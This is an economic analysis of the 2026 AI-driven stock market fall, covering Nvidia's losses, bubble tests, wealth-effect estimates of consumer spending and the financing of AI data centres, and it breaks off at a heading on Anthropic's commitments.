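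Nvidia therefore contributed 0.086 × 47.5, or about 4.1 of the 11.6 percentage points. That was about 35% of the fall, and the rest of the index fell by about 8%. Alphabet and Meta belong to the communication services sector, which made up about 9.8% of the index in mid-October by Der Stieg's figures, so they can have contributed at most about 2.3 points more. At least 45% of the fall came from companies other than these three.

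Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned halfway through the period, on 12 November. Nvidia's share price fell by about the same percentage before that day as after it, but the rest of the market behaved quite differently before and after, which the totals for the whole period don't show.

| | 6 October to 11 November | 11 to 20 November | Whole fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −27% | −28% | −47.5% |
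| Nasdaq Composite | −7.7% | −11.2% | −18.1% |
| S&P 500 | −2.6% | −9.3% | −11.6% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +1.9% | −8.3% | −6.5% |
| Nvidia's part of the S&P 500's fall | about 92% | about 19% | about 35% |

Up to 11 November, Nvidia's losses were almost as large as the whole decline in the S&P 500, while the Dow, an index of 30 large companies, rose. In October the technology sector fell 6.8%, but more than 70% of the stocks in the S&P 500 rose and the index lost less than 1%, according to EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026). Technology was about 39% of the index, so its fall lowered the index by about 2.7 percentage points, and gains in other sectors offset at least 1.7 of those points. Health care helped the index most in each of the last three weeks of October.

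Investors still distinguished between AI companies. On the day Huang resigned, Nvidia closed 4.34% lower, but its rivals AMD and Broadcom each rose more than 5%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager, argued that customers would buy other companies' chips if Nvidia's fell behind. Nvidia's stock had already fallen 27% by then, partly because the public controversy around Huang began before he resigned.

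Stocks fell broadly over the next week, and doubts about AI were only one reason. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier and well above forecasts, but its shares soon gave up their gains. Traders saw about a 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as Nvidia's post-earnings rally fizzles* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as Anthropic debut fails to lift AI trade* (2026) reported that all 11 sectors fell on 19 November, with the Dow losing 2.19% and the Nasdaq 2.25%. Worries about interest rates explain such an even fall better than worries about AI do.

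The next day looked more like an AI sell-off. The Nasdaq fell 5.28% and the Dow 1.93%, while bond yields dropped sharply, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026). Technology shares fell 7.11% and accounted for about 2.7 percentage points of the S&P 500's 3.7-point loss, based on their late-October weight in the index. Nvidia fell 14% after reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission was examining its accounting. 楚楚 noted that the reports did not specify the issue and that an inquiry does not itself mean wrongdoing.

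Bénédicte Lowe, a strategist at BNP Paribas, told Xinhua that "No market can weather a proper unwind of the tech trade". The market did withstand a partial one in October. November may have differed because interest rates were rising, which reduces the value of nearly all shares at once, or because a loss of confidence that began with AI spread more widely. It isn't possible to tell which from prices alone.

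### Checking the figures

Accounts of the fall differ, partly because they use different dates and indexes. Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026) put the S&P 500 only about 5% below its high, because it appeared on 17 November, before the worst days. 凤凰网 gave Nvidia's loss as 46%, measured from 2 October instead of 6 October. It also reported that the Nasdaq 100 was 20% below its high, the usual definition of a bear market. That index contains only the 100 largest non-financial companies on the exchange and is more heavily weighted toward technology than the Nasdaq Composite.

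Other differences are errors. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Drops Nearly 4% as Nasdaq Leads a Broad Market Selloff* (2026) gave losses of 3.97% for the S&P 500 and 5.57% for the Nasdaq on 20 November, probably from prices taken before the final ones were available. Xinhua gave 3.70% and 5.28%. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026) supports Xinhua's figures. It reported that the S&P 500 stood at 7,182.78, up 272.39 points since Friday 20 November, which puts that Friday's close at 6,910.39, exactly Xinhua's value. The same calculation confirms Xinhua's closing value for the Nasdaq.

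### The rebound

Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November. Its shares rose 31.5% that day and fell 5.9% the next, a net gain of about 24%. Nvidia then made up only about 5.1% of the S&P 500, so the gain accounted for about 1.2 percentage points of the index's 4.2% rise over the two days. At Nvidia's October weight, the same gain would have added 2.0 percentage points. After the two days, the shares were still about 35% below their 6 October price, because they had fallen 47.5% before the reinstatement and needed a 90% rise to recover.

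The recovery reached well beyond AI. By 25 November, the Dow had gained 4.2% for the week, the Nasdaq 4.3% and the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, 4.7%. On 27 November, the S&P 500 finished its best week in more than a year (Troise, 2026, *Stocks jump to close out an erratic week*). The market then weakened again, and the Nasdaq closed at 24,187 on 4 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*), about 7% above its November low and 12% below its record.

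Market falls of this size usually stop before they become bear markets, which are falls of 20% or more. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade counted 15 falls of at least 10% since 1983, only five of which reached 20%, according to 凤凰网. This record is a useful but limited guide, because few of those falls came when ten companies made up so much of the index.

### Whether prices are too high

Analysts most often judge share prices by the forward price-earnings ratio, the price divided by the profits analysts expect over the next 12 months. According to Capital Group, the Magnificent Seven's ratio rose from about 23 in September 2022 to 31 three years later, and the other companies' ratio rose from about 14 to 20. Optimism had therefore spread well beyond AI companies.

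A low price-to-earnings ratio means a share is cheap only if profits last. Nvidia earned $2.68 a share in the quarter to October 2026, or $10.72 at an annual rate. On that basis its share price was about 22 times earnings on 6 October and about 12 times on 20 November, which is very low for a company whose revenue had just doubled. Either the shares had become cheap or investors expected profits to fall, perhaps because customers would order fewer chips once the shortage ended.

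The cyclically adjusted ratio, which the economist Robert Shiller popularised, divides the price by average profits over the past ten years, after inflation, to reduce the effect of an unusually good year. But it makes prices look too high when profits have moved to a lasting higher level. Suppose shares trade at 25 times current profits. If profits have grown by 7% a year for a decade, their ten-year average is 75% of the latest figure and the adjusted ratio is 33. If profits have grown by 15% a year, the average is 58% and the adjusted ratio is 43, even though the shares cost the same relative to today's profits. In September 2026 analysts expected S&P 500 profits to grow 28.5% in the third quarter, which would be the third quarter in a row above 25%, according to FactSet. Growth that fast pushes the adjusted ratio up relative to the forward one.

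A valuation based on future cash flows is more thorough but very sensitive to its assumptions. If a company's cash flow grows at a constant rate g and investors require a return of r, its shares are worth

value = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

With a required return of 9% and growth of 5%, the shares are worth 25 times next year's cash flow. With growth of 6%, the multiple is 33, so a disagreement of one percentage point about growth changes the value by a third. If rising interest rates push the required return to 10% and growth stays at 5%, the multiple falls to 20. This is one reason the prospect of higher rates in November could have lowered share prices even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

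### Statistical tests for a bubble

Economists call a price a bubble when people pay it mainly because they expect to sell to someone else for more. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) uses the usual model, which splits the price P into a part justified by future cash flows, F, and a bubble part, B. For investors to keep holding the shares, B must be expected to grow at the return they require. If they require 8% a year and think there is a 10% chance that the bubble will burst within the year, B must grow by 20% if it survives, because 0.9 × 1.20 = 1.08. Statistical tests for bubbles look for this faster-than-ordinary growth.

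The most widely used tests, called SADF and GSADF, estimate an equation for changes in the price. Leaving out some correction terms, it is

Δyₜ = α + β yₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where y is usually the logarithm of the price or of a ratio such as price to earnings, and ε is random noise. If β is zero, price changes do not depend on the current level. If β is negative, the price tends to return to an average. If it is positive, each rise makes the next one larger, which economists call explosive growth. The SADF test repeats the estimate over longer and longer periods from a fixed starting date and keeps the strongest result. GSADF also varies the starting date, so it can find several bubbles in one series. Economists have used these methods to date the Nasdaq's run-up in the 1990s.

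Profits can also grow explosively, especially in young industries, so the price of a company whose revenue doubles in a year can look like a bubble. Testing the ratio of price to profits reduces this problem but does not remove it, because prices rise ahead of profits when investors correctly expect growth.

Another test, the log-periodic power law (LPPL), fits a curve in which prices rise faster than exponentially and swing up and down more and more rapidly as a critical date approaches. The curve has seven parameters, including the critical date, so quite different curves can fit the same prices and estimates of the date can be unstable. A newer version adds measures of media hype and investor sentiment, which risks fitting past bubbles too closely and failing on the next one.

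Correctly detecting a run-up in share prices does not by itself give investors a reason to sell. Wang and Chen cite research by Greenwood and colleagues showing that industries whose shares have risen sharply are more likely to crash but do not earn lower returns on average.

### A verdict of local bubbles

Wang and Chen concluded in May 2026 that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They saw signs of a bubble in privately owned model developers with very high valuations, in application companies with thin profits and in speculative data centre projects. They thought the largest listed suppliers of chips and computing had much firmer support because of their real revenue, high margins and products in short supply.

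Wang and Chen base their verdict on a review of other people's evidence. They describe the statistical tests and plan how to apply them to AI shares, but the paper doesn't show that AI shares passed or failed. They also acknowledge a problem that the economist Eugene Fama raised. Any test for overpricing also tests the model used to calculate the right price, so a share may look too expensive only because the model leaves out some future source of profit.

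A more serious problem is that some of the revenue supporting chip companies' share prices comes from the same developers whose valuations Wang and Chen doubt, by way of the cloud companies. If those developers ran short of money, a local bubble could become a general one. Wang and Chen could also be too pessimistic about the developers, because growth as fast as Anthropic's can make a very high valuation look modest within a couple of years.

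Nvidia, which is in the group Wang and Chen considered best supported, lost nearly half its value in under seven weeks in the autumn, but a price can fall that far without having been a bubble. Its shares then rose by almost a third in one day because its chief executive came back, which changed little about how many chips its customers needed that quarter. Whether $239 in early October or $126 in late November was closer to the right price depends mostly on whether Nvidia can keep earning more than $10 a share each year.

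## Estimating how far share prices support spending and confidence

Nvidia lost nearly half its market value in the autumn of 2026 while its sales kept growing. A market fall like that can still slow the economy, because people whose savings shrink may spend less. Economists call the change in people's spending when their wealth rises or falls the wealth effect. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, has argued that the wealth effect did more to support demand than companies' capital spending on AI did.

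In 2010 Ben Bernanke, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that higher share prices make consumers richer and more confident, so they spend more, and their spending raises incomes and profits "in a virtuous circle" (quoted in Real Investment Advice's *The Wealth Effect Is Not Always Virtuous*).

| Link | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Expectations about AI raise share prices | Price moves that follow news about AI, not news about interest rates |
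| Higher share prices raise household wealth | Data on which households own the shares |
| Greater wealth raises spending | An estimate of the spending that each extra dollar of wealth causes |
| Higher spending supports profits and investment | Rising profits and investment outside the AI companies |

In autumn 2026, share prices moved with news about AI on some days and with interest rates on others, which only partly supports the first link, from AI news to share prices. The last link, from household spending back to AI companies, is weak. Nvidia sells to data centre owners, so it gains little when a household spends more on restaurants. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gain when people shop more and advertisers compete for them, though, so part of the money returns to companies that build data centres.

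Evidence on profits elsewhere is mixed. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo, found profit margins rising at the Magnificent Seven and flat at the other S&P 500 companies. FactSet found strong profit growth at those other companies in the second quarter, but they include Micron, whose profits come from the AI boom. Most of the research is about the third link, from wealth to spending.

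### Cents per dollar of wealth

The formula for the wealth effect is short:

ΔC = m × ΔW

ΔW is the change in household wealth, ΔC is the resulting change in yearly spending, and m is the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the extra spending from each extra dollar of wealth. Economists usually quote the MPC in cents.

The marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is small because people tend to spread a gain over many years. Suppose a retired couple gain $100,000 on their shares, plan for 25 more years and earn 2% a year after inflation on what they keep. They could spend about $5,100 more each year, or 5.1 cents per dollar of the gain. A younger couple planning for 50 years could spend about $3,200 more a year.

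Beach, Gamber and Moran, three economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated the MPC from national data. Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, start from the equation

C = α(Y − T) + βW + T

where C is consumption, Y is disposable income, T is government transfers such as pensions and benefits, and W is household wealth. They assume that households spend all their transfers. The coefficient β is the MPC out of wealth. For 1964 to 2011 they found a β of about 3.5 cents.

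After 2011, households spent about 4% less than this equation predicted. When Beach and colleagues let β change in 2012, it fell from 3.3 cents to 2.7. They attribute most of the decline to the growing share of wealth held by the fifth of households with the highest incomes. Those households spent only 0.8 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, while the other four-fifths spent 7.5 cents. If the top fifth own 72% of all wealth, the average is 0.72 × 0.8 + 0.28 × 7.5, or about 2.7 cents, and it falls as their share grows.

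Beach and colleagues estimated that households spend just over 5 cents of each extra dollar of housing wealth, but only slightly above 1 cent of each extra dollar of share wealth. Differences in ownership explain almost half of that gap, because richer households own most of the shares.

In national data, spending and wealth can rise together even if neither causes the other, because good news about the economy can raise share prices and also make people expect better pay. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2019) addresses this problem by comparing areas of the country. When the national market rises, areas whose residents own more shares gain more wealth. Employment and pay in those areas rose more than elsewhere in industries that serve local customers, such as restaurants, but not in industries that sell to the rest of the country. Extra spending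 by local shareholders would produce this pattern, whereas general good news should help both kinds of industry. The paper uses the pattern to estimate an MPC of 3.2 cents a year for each dollar of stock wealth.

Their estimate is the best answer to the common-cause objection, but it measures only differences between places. If higher spending nationwide leads the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, the national effect will be smaller than the local one.

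Households may also hold back because they expect share prices to fall again. If the retired couple expected to lose half their gain, they would spend about $2,600 a year instead of $5,100. Di Maggio, Kermani and Majlesi, in *Stock Market Returns and Consumption*, found some support for such caution in Swedish records of what households owned. People spent much more readily out of dividends, which arrive as cash, than out of gains on shares they still held. The gains on AI shares have come mostly as higher prices. If households have spent little of those gains, share prices support the economy less, but a market fall would also do less damage because households would have less spending to cut.

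### Half of consumption growth in 2025

US consumption grew by 2.1% in 2025 despite new tariffs, high inflation and uncertainty about government policy. Bigot and Espic (2026) examined why in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, written for France's central bank. The S&P 500 rose by about 80% over the three years to the end of 2025.

They used an error correction model, which combines quick influences on spending with a slow return to its normal level. In simplified form,

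Δc = quick influences − λ(c₋₁ − c*₋₁)

where Δc is the growth of consumption in a quarter, c₋₁ is its level in the previous quarter and c*₋₁ is the level that income and wealth would normally support. The speed of return is λ. If λ were 0.1 and households were spending 1% less than normal, the model would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the next quarter.

The short-term influences are growth in income, government transfers, household credit and the S&P 500, plus changes in unemployment. For the normal level, Bigot and Espic followed Beach and colleagues in separating the wealth of the highest-income 20% of households from that of the other 80%. They fitted the model to quarterly data from 1990 to 2019 and used it to explain later years.

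Rising household wealth accounted for around half of consumption growth in 2025, or about one percentage point. This effect is large but plausible. Consumption was about $20 trillion, so one point was roughly $200 billion. If households spend 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, their wealth would have had to rise by about $7.5 trillion to add that much spending.

Bigot and Espic's result covers all household wealth, though people often repeat it as if share prices alone had produced half of the growth, as Econbrowser did in November 2026. Shares made up nearly 40% of gross household wealth in 2025, and most of the rest was in homes, pensions and bank deposits. Shares probably still accounted for most of the effect that year, since Bigot and Espic found no significant short-term effect from house prices once they allowed for growth in credit.

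Wealth's share of growth also looks large partly because another source, households' catch-up spending after the pandemic, had largely ended by 2025.

Goldman Sachs economists estimated a much smaller effect than the full point that Bigot and Espic attribute to wealth over the same year. Changes in wealth took about 0.2 points off annualised consumption growth in the second quarter of 2025 and added about 0.3 in the third, according to investingLive's *Wealth effects flip from drag to boost for US consumption* (2025). The second-quarter loss came from earlier falls in share and house prices, so spending seems to follow wealth with a delay.

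### What a $3 trillion loss would do

In early November 2026 Menzie Chinn worked out in Econbrowser what would follow if the stock market did not recover from a $3 trillion loss. At 2.7 cents per dollar,

0.027 × $3 trillion = $81 billion

US GDP is about $31 trillion a year, so the loss of spending would be about 0.25% of GDP, or 0.4% of consumption. Consumption had grown by 2.5% in the year to the third quarter, and Chinn concluded that this loss alone would not make GDP shrink. He added that a disorderly fall could raise uncertainty, which also reduces demand.

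Chinn applied 2.7 cents to shares, citing Bigot and Espic, but they do not state that figure. It matches Beach and colleagues' estimate for all net wealth after 2012. Their estimate for shares alone is little more than a third as large. Other economists think shares affect spending far more. Bernard Yaros of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics put the MPC for shares at 5 cents, up from less than 2 in 2010 (Ma, 2025, *It’s getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*). Oxford Economics' *US Wealth effects are a major swing factor for the consumer outlook* (2026) gave 4 cents for shares and 2 for housing.

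| Estimate | Cents per dollar | Spending lost on $3 trillion | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beach and colleagues, shares | about 1 | $30 billion | 0.10% |
| Beach and colleagues, all wealth after 2012 | 2.7 | $81 billion | 0.26% |
| Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, shares | 3.2 | $96 billion | 0.31% |
| Oxford Economics, shares, 2026 | 4 | $120 billion | 0.39% |
| Yaros, shares, 2025 | 5 | $150 billion | 0.48% |

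The estimates vary widely, but even the highest is below 0.5 per cent of GDP. The actual loss of GDP could be smaller, because foreign investors own part of the US market and some of the spending households cut would have gone on imports. A multiplier would make the loss larger, as restaurants and shops with fewer customers cut their own spending.

Ma also gives Yaros's estimate as a 0.05% rise in spending for every 1% rise in stock wealth, as if this equaled 5 cents per dollar. The two agree only if households' shares are worth one year's consumption. If the shares were worth $50 trillion and annual consumption were $20 trillion, a 1% rise in stock wealth would be $500 billion and a 0.05% rise in spending would be $10 billion, or 2 cents per dollar. Yaros's other results fit 5 cents per dollar better.

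### How much of the wealth comes from AI

Chinn's sum covers the whole stock market. A claim about AI needs one more factor:

ΔC = m × a × ΔW

where a is the share of the change in wealth that comes from AI. Nvidia, Alphabet and Meta together account for at most 55% of the S&P 500's fall between 6 October and 20 November. If half of a $3 trillion loss came from AI shares, the AI part of the spending cut would be about $40 billion at 2.7 cents, or 0.13% of GDP. Counting memory makers and other suppliers would raise the share, and leaving out losses that came from higher interest rates would lower it.

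JPMorgan analysts estimated in October 2025 that 30 AI-linked stocks had added more than $5 trillion to household wealth in a year and raised annual spending by about $180 billion, or 0.9% of consumption, as Ma reported. This implies that each dollar of added wealth raised annual spending by at most 3.6 cents. Yaros estimated that a year of gains in the technology sector alone would raise annual spending by nearly $250 billion, more than 20% of the total increase. That share is smaller than the "half" estimated by Bigot and Espic, but the bases probably differ. Bigot and Espic measured growth after inflation, which came to about $420 billion in 2025, and $250 billion would be about 60% of that.

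The most recent estimate comes from Goldman Sachs's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, who calculated in October 2026 that AI wealth had added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year, equal to 0.25% of GDP, according to Lichtenberg. The French result leads to a similar figure. If shares produced three-quarters of the gain in household wealth in 2025, and the Magnificent Seven produced 41% of the gain in shares, as they did over the first nine months of that year, AI would account for about 0.3 points of the one point of consumption growth. A claim about half of consumption growth then becomes a claim about roughly a seventh of it. The three-quarters is only a guess, however, and Apple and Tesla are doubtful AI companies.

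Hatzius expects the boost to growth to fade over the next year, gradually if shares do reasonably well and faster if AI shares keep falling. It would fade even if share prices held steady. If AI shares made households $5 trillion richer in one year and then stayed flat, yearly spending would rise by $150 billion, at 3 cents per dollar of added wealth. Spending would stay at that higher level the year after, so it would add nothing more to growth.

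Whether Bivens was right to rank the wealth effect above capital spending depends mainly on imports. Goldman's estimate of the wealth effect, 0.25% of GDP, is larger than AI investment's contribution in the estimates that put it near zero after subtracting imports. It is well below the contributions from AI investment estimated by Knightley (0.8 points) and by Soto and colleagues (an average of 0.52 points for 2025).

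### Who owns the shares

The richest tenth of US households own about 88% of shares and mutual fund assets, according to Federal Reserve data that Carbonaro reported. Still, 62% of adults in a 2025 Gallup poll said they owned some stock, directly or through a retirement account. More than 54% of Americans earning between $30,000 and $79,999 a year invest in the markets, according to a BlackRock Foundation survey, and over half of those investors started in the past five years.

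In a $3 trillion loss, the richest tenth would lose $2.64 trillion and everybody else $360 billion. Applying the group estimates of Beach and colleagues gives a surprising result:

- The richest tenth cut spending by 0.008 × $2.64 trillion, or about $21 billion.
- Everybody else cuts spending by 0.075 × $360 billion, or $27 billion.

The total is $48 billion, or 1.6 cents per dollar, and more than half of it comes from people who own only 12% of the shares. This estimate is rough because Beach and colleagues sorted households by income rather than wealth, and their 7.5 cents reflects homes and savings as well as shares. Many small investors also own shares through retirement accounts, which they cannot easily draw on. However, Di Maggio and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swedish data, where the poorer half of households spent 23% of their share gains, against about 3% for the wealthiest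 30%.

Rich households can still matter more than their low MPC suggests, because they spend so much. The top tenth of earners accounted for half of all consumer spending in the second quarter of 2025, according to Moody's research that Ma cited. Axios' *Wall Street is wary of stocks beating the economy* (2025) argued that a market fall is riskier for the economy when share gains and consumer spending depend on the same narrow group. But high earners also have high salaries, so the Moody's figure does not show how much of their spending depends on share prices. If the top tenth made the whole $81 billion cut, their spending would fall by only about 0.8%.

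Oxford Economics found that spending on non-essentials responds more to changes in wealth than spending on essentials does. A market fall would therefore hurt hotels, restaurants and luxury shops more than supermarkets, and many of the workers who lost hours would own few shares.

### Investors, companies and households

Commentators often say that high share prices support "confidence", which can mean investors' expectations of future profits, companies' plans to invest or the mood of households. These three did not move together in 2026.

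Share prices already reflect investors' expectations, so high prices are not separate evidence of their confidence. Profit forecasts are a better check. They were very high in September, yet AI shares fell that autumn, so investors had apparently become less sure that such profits would last.

Judging how share prices affect companies' investment plans requires evidence from firms outside AI, since the large data centre owners have their own reasons to build. Jeffrey Korzenik, chief economist at Fifth Third Commercial Bank, told Marketplace that a serious market decline could make even unrelated manufacturers doubt the economy and put off buying things like robots. That may be true, but rising share prices did not have the opposite effect. Companies outside AI cut their equipment spending in late 2025, after three years of strong gains in share prices. If high prices did little to encourage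 these companies, a moderate fall may also have little effect on them, though a crash that frightened their customers or lenders could have a larger one.

The University of Michigan regularly surveys households, and its index of consumer sentiment stood at 46.3 in early October 2026, down from 53.6 a year earlier, according to Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). The university published that figure on 9 October, three days after the S&P 500 reached its record. Households complained about the cost of living and expected inflation of 4.7% over the next year.

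Consumer sentiment then rose while share prices fell. On 20 November, the worst day of the market fall, dpa-AFX's *USA* (2026) reported that the Michigan index had reached 51.5 for the month. Joanne Hsu, the survey's director, said cheaper petrol had eased the finances of people with little wealth, although respondents also mentioned growing worry about a possible AI bubble. The index rose again to 55.7 in early December and expected inflation fell to 3.5%, according to Reuters' *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December* (2026).

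Another index, from the business research group the Conference Board, jumped from 91.9 to 103.3 in November, its highest level since January 2025. One of the group's economists credited consumers' strong view of the job market and the end of uncertainty about the midterm elections, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Consumer Confidence Came Roaring Back in November, Conference Board Says* (2026). Chinn shows in Econbrowser's *November Confidence Boost Interpreted* (2026) that most of the jump came from independents and Democrats, whose party had just won Congress. Sentiment in the Michigan survey was still fairly low after its December rise, even when corrected for bias, according to his *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), also in Econbrowser.

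High share prices did not keep the general public confident, and a market fall of nearly 12% did not lower confidence further. Consumer prices, jobs and politics mattered more. But household spending grew at a 4.2% rate in the third quarter of 2026, when sentiment was very low, so weak sentiment does not rule out a strong wealth effect. Surveys give a person with a small pension pot about the same weight as a millionaire, who spends far more. In October sentiment dropped steeply among people with lower incomes and smaller stock portfolios, but the overall index slipped by only 1.8 points, so people with larger portfolios probably felt better. Share gains can raise spending by letting those people afford more, even if national confidence does not rise.

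### Whether older estimates still hold

Most of these estimates come from data that end before 2020, and one such relationship has already broken down. The equation that Beach and colleagues fitted to data from 1964–2011 kept overestimating consumption afterwards, including after the pandemic. Bigot and Espic reduce the risk of a similar error by treating the richest 20% of households separately, but their model still assumes that people in 2025 responded to wealth much as they had between 1990 and 2019.

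Economists disagree about whether the effect of wealth on consumption has strengthened or weakened. Beach and colleagues concluded that share and house prices now move consumption less than they used to. Bigot and Espic found that the influence of wealth on consumption had grown since the early 1990s. Mitra and Rapach of the Atlanta Fed found in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* (2026) that the response to stock wealth had strengthened. Yaros says it might have strengthened because retirees, who live partly on their wealth, make up more of the population, and because news about the market reaches people faster.

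Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Beach and colleagues measure the response to one extra dollar, while many forecasters care about the response to a 10% change in prices, which also depends on how many dollars households have at stake. The effect of a 10% change on consumption is

0.10 × m × W / C

where W / C is wealth as a multiple of yearly consumption. If m falls from 3.3 cents to 2.7, a 22% rise in that multiple cancels the decline, and any further rise makes spending more sensitive to market swings than before. Greater wealth cannot explain Oxford Economics' figures, though, because they show a larger response to each dollar.

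Spending figures for the fourth quarter of 2026 may not show whether the fall in share prices reduced consumption. If households spread an $81 billion cut evenly over a year, annualised consumption growth would slow by about 0.4 percentage points. BEA revised its estimate of third-quarter consumption growth by as much within four weeks. Share prices also recovered part of their loss in late November, so any cut is probably smaller and even harder to detect.

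## Checking who pays for the investment and whether it can pay back

High share prices also help companies pay for data centres, because they can raise the same money by selling fewer shares. If the market fell, the amount of construction that stopped would therefore depend on how companies were paying for it. A company that uses its own earnings can keep building through a bad year in the markets, but one that needs a new loan every few months cannot.

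To check a company, an analyst can work out how much of its spending its own cash covers, how much it borrows and from whom, and how much income it needs to repay the loans. If its own cash covers all the spending, the other steps matter much less.

### Own cash against capital spending

Cash from operations is what customers pay a company minus its running costs, before it buys buildings or machines. Dividing it by capex, the company's spending on these, shows how much of that spending it could cover from its own operations. These rounded figures come from the companies' published results.

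| Company | Period | Cash from operations | Capex | Cash divided by capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 2025 | $165 billion | $91 billion | 1.8 |
| Meta | 2025 | $116 billion | $72 billion | 1.6 |
| Microsoft | 2025 | $161 billion | $118 billion | 1.4 |
| Amazon | 2025 | $140 billion | $130 billion | 1.1 |
| Oracle | Year to November 2025 | $22 billion | $35 billion | 0.6 |
| CoreWeave | 2024 | $2.7 billion | $8.7 billion | 0.3 |

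In 2025 the four largest data centre owners could have paid for everything they built and had about $170 billion left for dividends, share buybacks and acquisitions. The ratio makes Microsoft's position look worse than it was, because its capex includes leases that it pays off over many years.

That surplus has probably shrunk or disappeared in 2026. Nvidia expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion this year. The top five companies in the table generated about $600 billion in operating cash flow in their latest periods, which would have to rise by about a third to match that spending. The hyperscalers are borrowing more, according to *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* by two International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026).

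Oracle and CoreWeave depended on outside money before this year's increase. Early in 2026, Oracle planned to raise $45–50 billion that year, about half of it by selling shares and similar securities. CoreWeave's own cash covered less than a third of its capital spending in 2024, so it needed lenders to keep building at that pace.

### How companies raise the rest

The simplest way for a company to borrow is to sell bonds, which pay fixed interest and which investors can trade. The company backs its bonds with all of its income, so firms with strong finances can borrow cheaply. Large technology companies now sell bonds in euros too, and the European Central Bank (ECB) warned that this exposes European investors directly to American AI spending, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026).

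Private credit means loans from investment funds, which raise their money mainly from insurers, pension funds and wealthy people. The funds lend at higher interest rates to companies that would struggle to sell bonds. Investors rarely trade these loans, so outsiders can't tell from a market price when a borrower gets into trouble.

A company can also have someone else borrow for it. In October 2025 Meta and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a separate company to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the company and Meta owns 20%. The company borrows the money and owns the buildings, and Meta rents them. Most of the debt therefore stays off Meta's balance sheet, although Meta's rent repays it.

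Financiers have used the same structure for chips. Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, arranged about $36 billion of debt for a vehicle that would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment. About $31 billion of this was senior notes and $4.5 billion was junior notes, whose holders would normally take losses first. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors put the vehicle's debt at about $35 billion and found that Broadcom, which supplies the chips, had guaranteed $29 billion of it. The details were spread across the filings of four other companies, so an investor who read only Anthropic's accounts could easily have missed the guarantee.

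The rent has to repay that debt. If the notes paid 7% interest and the vehicle repaid them in equal yearly payments over five years, it would need about $8.5 billion a year, which is an eighth of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter 2026 pace. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would have to find another tenant for the chips, and Broadcom would have to cover losses on the part it guaranteed.

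### Following $10 billion through three companies

Suppliers also invest in their customers. In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. If Nvidia invested its full $10 billion, Anthropic spent it all at Microsoft, and Microsoft spent 60% of that on Nvidia chips, Nvidia would get $6 billion back as sales.

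| Payment | Amount | How the companies record it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia buys Anthropic shares | $10 billion | An investment for Nvidia and new capital for Anthropic |
| Anthropic rents computing from Microsoft | $10 billion | Sales for Microsoft and a cost for Anthropic |
| Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia | $6 billion | Sales for Nvidia and capex for Microsoft |
| Anthropic's customers pay for its models | Depends on demand | Sales for Anthropic |
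| Nvidia sells its Anthropic shares | Depends on the share price | A gain or loss for Nvidia |

By the third payment, Microsoft and Nvidia have together reported $16 billion of sales, all of it funded by Nvidia's own $10 billion. No outside customer has paid anything yet. In practice, Microsoft would buy many of the chips before Anthropic's payments arrived, but the totals would be the same.

The sales are real, since Microsoft delivers computing and Nvidia delivers chips, but they are a poor measure of demand until Anthropic's customers make the fourth payment. If those customers don't spend enough, Nvidia both loses a buyer for its chips and sees its shares in Anthropic lose value. Makers of telephone equipment had a similar problem around 2000. They had lent customers the money to buy from them, and many of those customers failed.

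Anthropic's deal with Microsoft and Nvidia now looks safer than it did when they signed it. The two suppliers promised to invest at most $15 billion, half of Anthropic's $30 billion purchase, and Anthropic earned $17 billion from its customers in the third quarter of 2026. But Anthropic has made similar promises to others. Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest up to $25 billion on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

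Vamvakidis and Wu reported the results of an IMF review of 14 such deals since 2023. Companies had received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, and had promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue in return. The equity and debt together equal 68% of the promised revenue, but the companies must repay the debt. They can spend only the equity, about 21% of the promised revenue, without outside customers eventually having to cover the cost.

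### Anthropic's commitments and quarterly loss

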